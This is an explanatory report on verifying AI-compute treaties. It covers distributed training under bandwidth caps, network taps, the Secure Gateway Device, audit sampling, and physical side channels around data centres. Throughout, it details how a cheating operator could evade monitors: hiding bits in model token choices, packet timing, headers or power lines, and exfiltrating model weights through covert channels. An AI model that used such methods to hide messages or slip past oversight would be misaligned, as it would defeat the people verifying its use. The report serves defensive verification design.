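The European Union's AI Act sets additional duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a Californian law applies above 10²⁶, and the 2025 proposal would ban training above 10²⁴. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed all three thresholds without any site large enough to require registration. However, the cost rises steeply, and the largest run would produce a model only about as good as a conventional run could produce with a fifth of the computation.

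Most of the loss usually comes from the number of copies, because averaging many different updates gives a less useful result. The corresponding term, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 in the simulated runs. The loss from infrequent synchronisation is much smaller. Rahman models it as

η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H

where α is now a measured coefficient, about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Increasing H from 50 to 500 steps would reduce η_H from about 0.92 to 0.87. If the formula holds that far, a cheater could adapt to a cap ten times lower and lose only about 5 per cent more computing. That would be a serious weakness in capacity limits, but the experiments behind the formula used smaller models and fewer sites.

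According to Rahman, training over a 100-megabit-per-second connection costs about three times as much as training in one cluster, and network delay hardly matters. That connection is 12.5 times as fast as the 1 MB/s cap, so although the simulation shows that ordinary internet speed is a weak barrier to training, it doesn't show that training could continue under the cap. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression in the simulator, then switched to 150-fold after Covenant-72B showed this was possible, and a cap based on current methods could become outdated just as quickly.

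Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing power, since a site with little memory can't hold a large model. Other suggested countermeasures include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Memory also matters for capped pods, because DiLoCo requires each pod to hold its own copy of the model. The 60-trillion-parameter model in Lucid Computing's example is too large for any pod to do this. But a 671-billion-parameter model would fit in a single pod, so a cap would have to stop the pods from combining their updates.

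### What the prototype did not test

The prototype's measurements were incomplete as well as easy for the prover to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want the prover to attest that the monitor covers every link between nodes, but their own monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. Data sent over a second network card or a management network would not have appeared in the figures.

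A limiter on separate hardware would be harder to bypass than a program on the server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits traffic at each tray, one of the drawers of chips in a rack. The prototype uses *data processing units* (DPUs), network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success but give no measurements of its speed, accuracy or resistance to tampering. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* found one such card too slow to fingerprint all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link, but limiting traffic is easier because it only requires counting bytes. The verifier would still need to control the card's software and check that no cable bypassed the card.

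*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that both removing fast connections and installing bandwidth limiters could be done securely with a year's preparation. It considers it feasible to set limits at least ten times lower than 1 MB/s. A limit that low would be enough for text but too low for the image traffic in the July experiment.

The measurements were made at small scale, so it is uncertain how far they apply to production clusters. A commercial service may spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers, and some of the resulting traffic could cross a limiter installed between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out research experiments, which use a significant share of AI chips, and non-AI work such as weather simulation.

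They also did not test reinforcement learning, which a cap might barely slow if hidden data centres calculated the updates. Such a test would need to measure incoming as well as outgoing traffic, because each new version of the model has to reach the capped pods.

Another untested method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. For a grid of parameters with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains two narrow grids with 2dr numbers in total, where r is a size the developer chooses. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, this is 1/256 of the original number. If the same ratio held across a whole model with 671 billion parameters, an uncompressed exchange at 1 MB/s would take about 87 minutes instead of 15.5 days, and hundredfold compression would cut it to less than a minute. LoRA is mainly used to adapt existing models, and Sarbakysh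 and Moskvin want further research on whether developers could also use it to train new ones.

Limits on traffic between pods cannot prevent training inside a single pod. Lucid Computing assumes that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can perform 2.88 × 10¹⁷ useful training operations per second. At that rate, one rack could complete 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than twice the limit in the 2025 proposal. In about 133 days, it could match the training computation of DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in 2024, without sending any gradients outside the rack.

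## Recording and auditing what crosses the boundary

The prover can meet condition 4 by accounting for the traffic that crosses a link instead of accepting a cap on the link. A *network tap* is a device that copies or intercepts this traffic. In the designs for AI data centres, the tap computes hash commitments to the traffic, and the prover keeps the underlying data. The verifier later asks the prover to explain a selection of the hashes.

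The most detailed design is the *Secure Gateway Device*, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It would record north-south traffic, mainly the questions and answers of language-model services. Nobody had tested the complete device when the paper appeared.

### Splitting light and intercepting it

The simplest tap for an optical fibre is a *passive splitter*. In one common type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. A 90/10 splitter lets 90 per cent of the light continue to its destination and diverts 10 per cent to the monitoring equipment. Engineers express the loss in decibels (dB):

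loss = −10 log₁₀(fraction of light that remains)

A 90/10 splitter, which sends 90% of the light down the main path and 10% to the monitor, loses about 0.5 dB on the main path and 10 dB on the monitoring path, plus up to about 0.3 dB for joints and imperfections. Fast links have little light to spare. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a 90/10 splitter should work on the single-mode fibre that connects distant equipment, but usually not on the multimode fibre common over short distances. Copper cables don't allow passive splitting.

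An *active tap* sits in the path of the data. It turns the incoming light into electrical signals, reads the bits and sends them on as new light. Engineers call this *optical-electrical-optical conversion*. Because the tap passes on only the bits, it removes any message the sender hid in the polarisation of the light. A splitter can't change the traffic, so it can't remove anything hidden in it.

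An active tap can also rewrite the bits. An *active warden* removes places where data could be hidden in traffic before sending it on. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1980s and built a software prototype in 2003. In 2020, Xing and colleagues built a faster version, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch.

Active taps delay traffic. Customers of a chatbot would hardly notice a few milliseconds, because a language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. The delay would be much more disruptive between chips that are training a model together. An active tap can also fail and cut the chips off from their customers. Cankaya estimates that this would cost about $100,000 a day in lost revenue for a unit of 256 chips.

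The equipment itself should be cheap. Cankaya calculates that a 256-chip unit serving text at full speed sends out about 0.77 gigabits per second, so a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if real traffic were 100 times greater, the parts for active taps would cost only about $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of the cost of a data centre that size. The cost estimate excludes physical security, and Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre.

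### One answer passes through the gateway

Customers' questions usually arrive encrypted. A gateway at the data centre decrypts them and passes them to the cluster, and the answers return the same way. The Secure Gateway Device would sit between this gateway and the cluster, where the traffic is readable.

Suppose the model begins an answer with "Hello". A server wraps this token in about 200 bytes of formatting, adds network headers and sends the packet towards the gateway. The device then performs four steps:

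1. It replaces header values that the sender could have chosen to convey a message.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets carry no message.
3. It computes a hash of the packet's content, usually together with the content of other packets.
4. It sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre, while the packet continues to the gateway.

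Headers have room for hidden messages. For example, a computer opening a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can convey almost 15 bits. The warden substitutes a random number and keeps a table of the originals so it can send replies to the right port. It sets unused padding to zero, which is easier to check than a random value. It doesn't use a fixed rule for the other fields because outsiders could then predict their values and hijack connections.

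Cankaya and colleagues leave open how many packets each hash should cover. If the device hashed every packet separately, a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, with one token per packet, would generate 200 petabytes of hashes a year. A single hash covering a whole month would take up almost no storage, but the prover would have to reproduce all of that month's traffic to explain it.

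Very small groups would also endanger customers' privacy. The device can't send the verifier an answer, but the verifier could hash likely answers until one matched the recorded hash. A single specialised chip can compute at most about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If each token has about 1,000 plausible successors, that is enough to try every six-token sequence and about half of all seven-token sequences. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing larger groups, such as 100 packets at a time.

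The prover has to store all the data that was hashed. In the same example, this comes to about 1,260 PB a year, which would fit on hard drives costing €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and compression would reduce the storage cost considerably.

Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. The device would then hash the encrypted data, and the prover would store the keys so that an auditor could decrypt the data later. This wouldn't work if the keys existed only inside protected chips that hid them even from the prover.

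### How each side checks the other's equipment

The verifier's hash processor reads customers' data, so the prover needs to check that the processor sends out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the processor sent. The comparison would expose any stolen data sent in place of a hash.

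The verifier's processor might still send correct hashes while encoding other information in their timing or in variations in the light. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to the prover, which converts them from light to electrical signals and back and sends them out at regular intervals. Because the verifier has no reason to trust this device, a second splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the verifier's processor, which can check that the hashes are unchanged.

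The random numbers for the headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues propose a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for example with a hash. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. In a shortened example, if the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result would be 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control or predict the result. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in order, so each side can check the warden's output through a splitter.

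The warden could alter an answer as well as its headers. Cankaya suggests that the prover place splitters before and after an active tap and compare the traffic.

Neither side has to trust a processor from the other, which avoids the dispute over shared chips. Both have to trust the splitters and other optical parts, but these contain no digital logic. Inspectors can examine them under a microscope or send randomly chosen ones to a laboratory. It is less clear what should happen if two processors disagree. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes an alarm channel that a hostile state couldn't disable.

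### An audit from hash to verdict

An audit can take place months after the traffic crossed the boundary. Cankaya proposes conducting it in a closed facility inside the prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The facility would have at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the verifier picks one that covers all 120 tokens of one answer and the first 30 of another. The audit would proceed as follows:

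1. The verifier sends the hash into the facility over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies both questions and answers, along with the model and the settings that produced the answers.
3. Each system rebuilds the 150 packets and checks that they give the same hash.
4. Each system runs the model again on the questions and compares the results with the recorded answers.
5. Software checks whether the work followed the agreed rules, such as a list of permitted models.
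6. The systems compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

Rerunning a large model requires powerful chips, which are also the hardest to trust. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the question and the model but not the recorded answer, so that a compromised chip couldn't copy it. A small, simple computer would then compare their result with the record.

An audit can fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed outright. If the data matches but the model gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the systems disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and an investigation begins. The verifier's system could cause disagreements deliberately, leaking one bit each time, so the two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

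Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. An American system called CIVET analysed radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result, so that they learned nothing else about the warheads' design.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data in it, might eventually replace the closed facility. In one demonstration, such a proof for 2,048 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. However, current proofs don't reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding, so their results may differ slightly from the recorded ones.

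### How many records to check

The verifier can't replay everything, but it can check a random sample. The formula is the same as for random inspections of network settings. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1 per cent of the records are false:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

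The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A verifier could therefore check 3,200 records from a small data centre or a large one with the same confidence.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
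| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If half of those checks miss it, p is effectively halved, and 3,200 checks have about an 80 per cent chance of exposing a false record.

Sampling is less reliable against a single theft. The 100,000-chip cluster's estimated output is 40 gigabytes per second, so a thief could send out a 1-terabyte (TB) model in 25 seconds. That is 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic, so 3,200 random checks of that day's records would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If the verifier spread the same number of checks over a year, the chance would be about 0.25 per cent. The verifier could improve these odds by also checking records that look unusual.

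Taps don't stop secret computation inside the cluster, so the verifier also has to compare the declared work with the cluster's total computing capacity to check whether the chips could have run a hidden task.

### Hidden messages that survive recording

The device would make covert communication much slower, but Cankaya and colleagues don't expect to eliminate it. They estimate what could remain and suggest countermeasures:

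| Where a message could hide | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period | About 19 bits per period on a 100-gigabit link | Send a fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Put the connections in a fixed order |
| Choice of words in the model's answers | About 0.1 bit per token | Replay the computation exactly, or add slight noise to the model's choices |
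| Interruptions presented as hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day for 200,000 chips | Look for unusual failure rates, or add artificial failures |

After these countermeasures, the prover could still send a little information by opening and closing connections.

The model's answers are by far the largest remaining risk. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second and the prover controls every answer:

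200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a 1 TB model would leave the data centre in about 2.3 days. A pod of 128 chips would have about 26 kilobits per second of hidden capacity, roughly a fortieth of the 1-megabit cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed. A recording device could therefore restrict hidden data more tightly than that cap while letting far more ordinary traffic through.

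The 0.1-bit figure comes from a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. If the auditor knows the starting number, or *seed*, behind these random choices, a replay should produce the same tokens, so the prover can't choose different ones to encode a message.

A replay may differ slightly from the original because computers round numbers during long calculations, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes a different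 number of requests together, and the small difference in the result can occasionally change the next token.

Rinberg and colleagues' method measures how likely each recorded token would be in an honest run with such rounding differences. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, they found that a sender could use less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, or roughly 0.1 bit. Another method, DiFR, replays an answer efficiently by processing all its tokens together instead of one at a time. Although the replay is inexact, it can detect whether the prover used a different version of the model, such as one with less precise numbers.

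Exact replay would reduce the capacity further, possibly almost to zero. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya reproduced an AI chip's rounding in software for a 4-billion-parameter model. An auditor would need to know the type of chip, the exact model, how the prover divided it among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes constantly, and the prover can log it.

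Secret computation might need very little outgoing capacity if only a short result matters. Cankaya estimates that smuggling out 0.1 per cent of the text from a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second. Strict controls might reduce the available capacity to around 100 bits per second, which would still be enough to send a password or a short set of instructions. Cankaya describes the figures behind this reduction as informed guesses. The Secure Gateway Device also does nothing to hidden messages in customers' questions.

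### What the record shows about the recipient

The record is strong evidence for condition 4, because the prover has to account for content it can no longer change. It is little evidence for condition 2, that each exit ends at its declared endpoint, because the hashes cover the packets' contents but not their headers and so don't commit the prover to a destination address.

Replaying an outgoing answer can confirm that the declared model produced it, but not who received it. The recipient could have been a student, a forbidden developer using an ordinary customer account, or both, and the hash would be the same in every case. The prover also owns the gateway that sends the answer to its destination, and that gateway lies beyond the recording device.

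In another protocol, Cankaya proposes recording the headers as well as the hashes. This would show the address on each packet when it passed the tap, but not where the packet finally went. Storing the headers would also take more space.

A second recording device at the sister site would give stronger evidence. If both devices grouped the packets the same way, the verifier could compare the hashes of what left the cluster with the hashes of what arrived. A match would show that the data reached the sister site, but it couldn't rule out a copy made on the way.

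The verifier can learn what an undeclared recipient could have obtained, even without knowing who the recipient is. If audits consistently show that only answers from permitted models leave the cluster, large transfers of gradients or weights are unlikely, apart from what the prover could hide in those answers. This helps enforce a limit on joint training, but is much less useful for an export rule that forbids certain customers from using the chips at all.

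The approach works best for traffic that the verifier can recompute, such as a model's answers. Nightly backups, maintenance sessions and hardware reports are harder to recompute. Cankaya and colleagues would use separate rules to limit details that nobody can check, such as exact chip temperatures. Cankaya asks how much of a real cluster's outgoing traffic could be explained from the data that went in. Operators of such clusters are best placed to answer this.

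### False alarms

An audit can fail because the prover cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or because the audit software made a mistake. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling which one happened the *attribution problem*. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but accepting every excuse would let a cheater blame the equipment.

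Suppose the verifier audits 10,000 records a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails by mistake. The verifier should expect about one false alarm a day. A prover who falsified one record in 10,000 would cause about one more failure a day. After a month there would be about 60 failures instead of 30, which would be strong evidence of a problem if the verifier knew the normal rate. But the prover could still offer an innocent explanation for any one of them.

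This weakens the deterrence sampling is meant to provide. If the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record but can prove cheating in only a quarter of those cases, the deterrence factor ε is effectively 0.24.

Cankaya proposes testing the system before an agreement takes effect to learn which faults are common. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, ending with a finding of error or malice. The proposal doesn't yet specify those investigations, and a procedure that works for a broken sensor may not settle a dispute between rival states.

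The difficulty also depends on the kind of check. Missing data or a mismatched hash has few innocent explanations if the equipment is reliable. Exact replay would remove the rounding errors that make other comparisons uncertain. Judgements about the purpose of a conversation are much less certain, especially if the auditor is an AI model that a prover could try to mislead. Verifying condition 4 may require only the mechanical checks, but an agreement that banned particular uses of AI would also require judgements about purpose.

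### The burden of exact replay

Exact replay requires every relevant part of the software to behave the same way each time. One component that adds numbers in an unpredictable order can break it, and every software update creates a new version to reproduce. If monitored clusters became slow or inconvenient as a result, developers would have a reason to move their work to chips outside the agreement.

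For inference, this burden may be smaller than it seems. Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that many fast systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software for its V4 model that gives the same result even when the batch size changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. Reproducible results also make training more stable, which gives developers their own reason to want them.

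Training is harder to replay. Each step depends on all the previous ones, so an auditor has to start from a saved version of the model and repeat the steps that followed. The relevant data may also be spread across thousands of chips. Cankaya estimates that recording it would require either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on much faster internal links.

Packets are a separate problem because ordinary networking software may divide the same answer into packets differently on each run, and a hash changes if even one bit differs. Cankaya refers to unpublished research on networking software that always produces identical packets for the same answer. Without such software, the prover has to store the original packet contents, which appears affordable for text services.

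### The case for coarse monitoring first

Simpler measurements could be in place sooner. Cloud providers already collect data on power use, chip activity and traffic, which often differ between training and inference. A suspicious reading would lead to an inspection and would not need to prove a violation by itself. Cankaya describes an early demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used such data to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size.

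Cankaya doubts that broad measurements would be enough for the agreements considered in the system overview. The total amount of computing, or the share spent on training, wouldn't show whether a developer was using a forbidden model, or a permitted one for a forbidden purpose. The data would also usually come from the prover's own equipment, as the traffic counts do in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype.

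The better choice depends on the rule being verified. Traffic counters could help enforce a limit on large training runs while engineers develop a recording device, particularly if the verifier controls the counters. They would do little to detect a forbidden customer or the gradual theft of a model. A verifier can also use both methods on the same links, starting with counters to record traffic volume and adding hashes later.

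### Which parts exist

Many of the components are already in commercial use. Telecommunications companies buy passive splitters by the million. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices from the network manufacturer Arista to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly so that regulators can check it. The German company Infodas makes a network card approved for secret government and NATO data. These products show that fast, reliable recording is possible, but they don't have to satisfy two rival states at once.

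The same is true of NetWarden, whose designers assumed that its owner would trust it. According to Cankaya, an international agreement would probably need a warden built into the circuits of a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip that its owner can configure after manufacture. Nobody has built such a warden yet.

Amodo Design has tested the hashing step on a 400-gigabit link. A link that fast can carry 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets every second, so a very short hash would soon give two different packets the same fingerprint. With N possible hashes, the first such collision occurs on average after about

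√(πN/2)

packets. For a 64-bit hash, this takes only about nine seconds at the maximum packet rate. A 128-bit hash would take about 1,200 years. The hash function must also prevent anyone from creating collisions deliberately, which simple error-checking codes don't do.

Amodo used one server to generate traffic and another, with a 32-core processor, to hash it. With packets of 1,500 bytes, the functions SipHash and AES-GMAC kept up with almost the full speed of the link. A third, BLAKE3, did so only with packets of 9,000 bytes. None of the three kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. Streamed answers consist of small packets, but the links that carry them would usually be much less busy.

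SipHash and AES-GMAC may be unsuitable for the Secure Gateway Device for another reason. Both need a secret key to compute a hash, so the prover would need the key to check the verifier's hashes. But neither function guarantees that someone with the key can't find different data with the same hash. BLAKE3 doesn't need a secret key and works faster on larger amounts of data, so hashing packets in groups could make it practical.

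A server on every link would also take up too much space in a large data centre. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, and intends to build an FPGA prototype. Cankaya estimates that a mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000 could read the headers and hash 400 gigabits per second using less than a quarter of its circuits. Amodo thinks the most important open question is exactly which data to hash so that the prover can reproduce it later.

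Cankaya and colleagues simulated their design in software at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They expect a small hardware demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. It would use one server for inference, one for verification and an FPGA between them. They also want security specialists to try to defeat it. The demonstration could test the cleaning, timing and hashing of packets, but not the physical monitoring the device depends on.

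## Finding exits that are not monitored

A cap or a tap works only on the link where inspectors installed it. If the cluster has an unmonitored exit, the prover can send hidden traffic through it, and the records from the monitored links will still look correct. Every cap and tap therefore depends on condition 1, that the verifier knows every exit. This is hard to prove because inspectors have to show that no other exit exists.

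In practice, inspectors may be able to show the weaker claim that they have found every fast exit and limited the rest to a rate too low to matter. An exit that carries a lot of data usually needs a cable, an antenna or a person with a storage device, and inspectors can look for all of these. Exits that escape an ordinary search tend to be much slower.

### Cables, radios and storage devices

A data centre has many connections besides those that carry customers' traffic. A cable between two buildings may contain over a hundred fibres, even if the operator uses only two. Servers commonly have a separate *management network*, which lets technicians restart a machine when its main connection has failed. Cooling pumps, power supplies and door locks may also have network connections, and laptops and phones contain radios. An honest prover could easily forget to declare some of these.

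Inspectors could start with the building plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks for hidden rooms and pipes by comparing a facility's design with the actual building, partly through visits during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, mainly to rule out rooms that could house undeclared clusters. The same visits could locate cable ducts, which are easiest to see before the builders cover them. In a finished building, inspectors would have to measure the rooms, lift the floor panels and follow each duct to its end.

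Inspectors would then trace the cables and count the ports to check whether they had missed any cables. Suppose a room has 40 servers with 3 ports each and 2 switches with 64 ports each, or 248 ports in total. Inspectors find plugs in 238 of them and seal the other 10. Two of the plugs belong to declared fibres that leave the room. Every cable that stays in the room takes up two ports, so the remaining 236 plugs should belong to 118 cables. If the inspectors can trace only 117, two plugs are unexplained, and either could lead to an undeclared device.

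For long fibres, a technician can use a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the reflections. These show the fibre's length and the position of most joints, so the test could reveal an unlisted splice in a roadside cabinet. The result is valid only for the day of the test. A port count can't include a port hidden inside a server's case.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outer boundary, the cables of the verifier's equipment, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Seals would be only one layer of protection, because a capable state might defeat them. Cameras are already standard in data centres, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site, like the IAEA's. The recordings should stay on site, because a live video feed would be another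 exit. For the same reason, Cankaya's sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

Baker and colleagues treat cameras and design checks as supplements. They think a determined prover could evade them, but would probably need help from builders or electricians, who might report it.

Removable storage can move more data than many cables. A memory card smaller than a thumbnail can hold 1 terabyte, and carrying out one card a day moves as much data as a link running constantly at 93 megabits per second. Searching everyone who leaves for such a card would be intrusive and could still miss it. Controlling access to the servers would probably be easier. Inspectors could seal unused data ports, accompany technicians during repairs and require the operator to destroy old drives inside the building.

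### Where to draw the perimeter

The *perimeter* is the physical boundary that data is supposed to cross only at monitored links. Cankaya compares several options for it in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. A perimeter can enclose a rack, a pod or the whole building, and a verifier can put smaller perimeters inside a larger one. Smaller perimeters leave less computing unobserved inside each one, but the verifier has to build and inspect more of them.

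The table shows the trade-off for a data centre with 200,000 chips in racks of 72. The last column is Lucid Computing's estimate for one rack multiplied by the number of racks, with no allowance for lost efficiency.

| Perimeter | Chips inside | Perimeters needed | Training operations possible inside in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 72 | About 2,800 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Eight-rack unit | 576 | About 350 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
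| Building | 200,000 | 1 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

An eight-rack unit could exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 50 days without sending anything across its perimeter. If the perimeter is drawn around the whole building, far more hidden work could take place inside it, including exchanges with an undeclared cluster in the next room.

How much small perimeters burden an operator depends on what the chips are doing. For inference, MIRI considers a pod the largest unit an operator needs to enclose, and estimates that only a few gigabits per second would normally have to cross its boundary. However, operators often use one pod to process prompts and another to generate answers, which requires sending large amounts of working data from the first to the second. These operators would have to put both pods inside one perimeter or do both jobs within each pod.

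Large-scale training is the hardest case because hundreds of fast links may cross each pod's boundary. Converting the light on every link to electrical signals and back would cost a few per cent of the monitored servers' price.

### Signals that bypass the cables

A building can leak information even if inspectors have accounted for every cable. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, makes sounds and draws varying amounts of power. These can each act as a *side channel*, a physical path that carries information outside the intended connections. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Intelligence agencies already knew about the problem, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had codenamed TEMPEST.

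In most of this research, the equipment's owner wants to stop leaks, but under an AI agreement the owner may be trying to cause one and could hide a transmitter inside a server. MIRI's survey covers radio, light, sound, electrical signals, and direct physical access to the machines. Sound can travel through air, solids or cooling water, and electrical signals through power cables, pipes or the water. Published experiments have reached speeds from about a kilobit to about 17 megabits per second. Heat and slow magnetic fields can also carry information, but so slowly that MIRI doesn't try to block them.

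MIRI claims that the number of possible channels is finite and that a defence can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it. A literature survey can't settle the question, because researchers keep discovering unexpected channels. In 2020, for example, a team recovered speech by watching a hanging light bulb through a telescope for tiny changes in brightness. But physics limits how much data any such channel can carry.

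### How noise limits a hidden signal

The *Shannon–Hartley theorem* gives this limit for a channel with random background noise:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the maximum number of bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. If the two are equal, SNR is 1 and each hertz of bandwidth can carry one bit per second. If the noise is much stronger, C is roughly proportional to SNR.

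Suppose a verifier wants to hold a radio band 1 gigahertz (GHz) wide to 1 kilobit per second (kb/s). The SNR can be no more than

SNR = 2^(1,000 / 10⁹) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

10 log₁₀(6.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ −62 decibels (dB)

The noise therefore has to be about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal. Real equipment would usually carry less than the theoretical maximum, so the limit gives the verifier some margin.

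The verifier can weaken the signal, add noise or do both. If a fraction *a* of the signal gets through the shielding,

SNR ≤ *a* × P_signal / P_noise

where P_signal is the strongest signal that inspectors and sensors would miss, and P_noise is the power of the noise. In decibels, the two effects add up. If the signal and noise started out equally strong, 40 dB of shielding and a 22 dB increase in noise would together reach −62 dB.

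Adding the two figures assumes that the shielding weakens only the signal. That is true for a signal entering the enclosure if the noise source is inside. For a signal going out, the walls weaken both the signal and the noise, so more shielding helps only once it has reduced the added noise below the natural background outside. MIRI's example design places the noise source inside the enclosure, so engineers would need to measure outward leakage directly instead of relying on the sum.

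### A metal enclosure for eight racks

MIRI's example design encloses eight racks of Nvidia chips in sheet metal. Air, water and cables enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, and doors give access for repairs. Some enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken radio signals by 100 dB over a wide range of frequencies. An AI pod's cooling, power and fibre connections would make that much harder to achieve, so MIRI proposes a cheaper enclosure supported by other defences.

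A *jammer* directs radio noise at the racks. The noise has to be unpredictable, or a receiver could subtract it. The noise could also hide suspicious signals from the verifier's own sensor. To avoid this, the verifier can pause the jammer briefly while the sensor listens, or give the sensor an exact copy of the noise to subtract. In one demonstration with ordinary radios, subtraction reduced the noise by 39 dB. The prover would then need a signal strong enough to get through the noise but too weak for the sensor to detect.

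The design combines several defences for each medium:

| Medium | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Radio and light in the air | Metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, noise, antennas |
| Power cables | Filters, noise that the verifier can subtract |
| Sound in the air | Metal panels, noise, sensors |
| Sound in solids | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing supports |
| Cooling water and pipes | Electrical grounding, a gap where the water falls through air |
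| Optical fibre | Conversion by the verifier's equipment, inspection |
| Drilling from below | A tempered glass plate under each rack that shatters |

Power cables are among the hardest exits to protect. A filter can block high frequencies, but it has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters usually leave several kilohertz of bandwidth open. MIRI estimates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could still carry between 640 kb/s and 4.3 Mb/s in total. Adding noise that the verifier can subtract might reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, or roughly 1 to 6 kb/s for all 64, which could still be as much as MIRI is willing to tolerate from all sources combined.

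If an agreement had to take effect quickly, MIRI would start with defences against radio emissions from standard components and signals in power lines. These channels need no hidden hardware and can carry a relatively large amount of data. Inspectors could add the other defences as suppliers produced more of the equipment.

### What fits into a few kilobits per second

MIRI would tolerate leakage of a few kilobits per second because preventing all leakage would be far more expensive. Its main example is a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, leaving through a 5 kb/s channel:

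70 × 10⁹ × 8 bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.5 years

Joint training would be even less practical. One compressed update from the Covenant-72B project was about 2 gigabytes (GB) and would take 37 days to send.

The argument is much weaker for smaller files. Approximate times at 5 kb/s are:

| Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
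| A ten-page description of a new training method | 30 kilobytes | 48 seconds |
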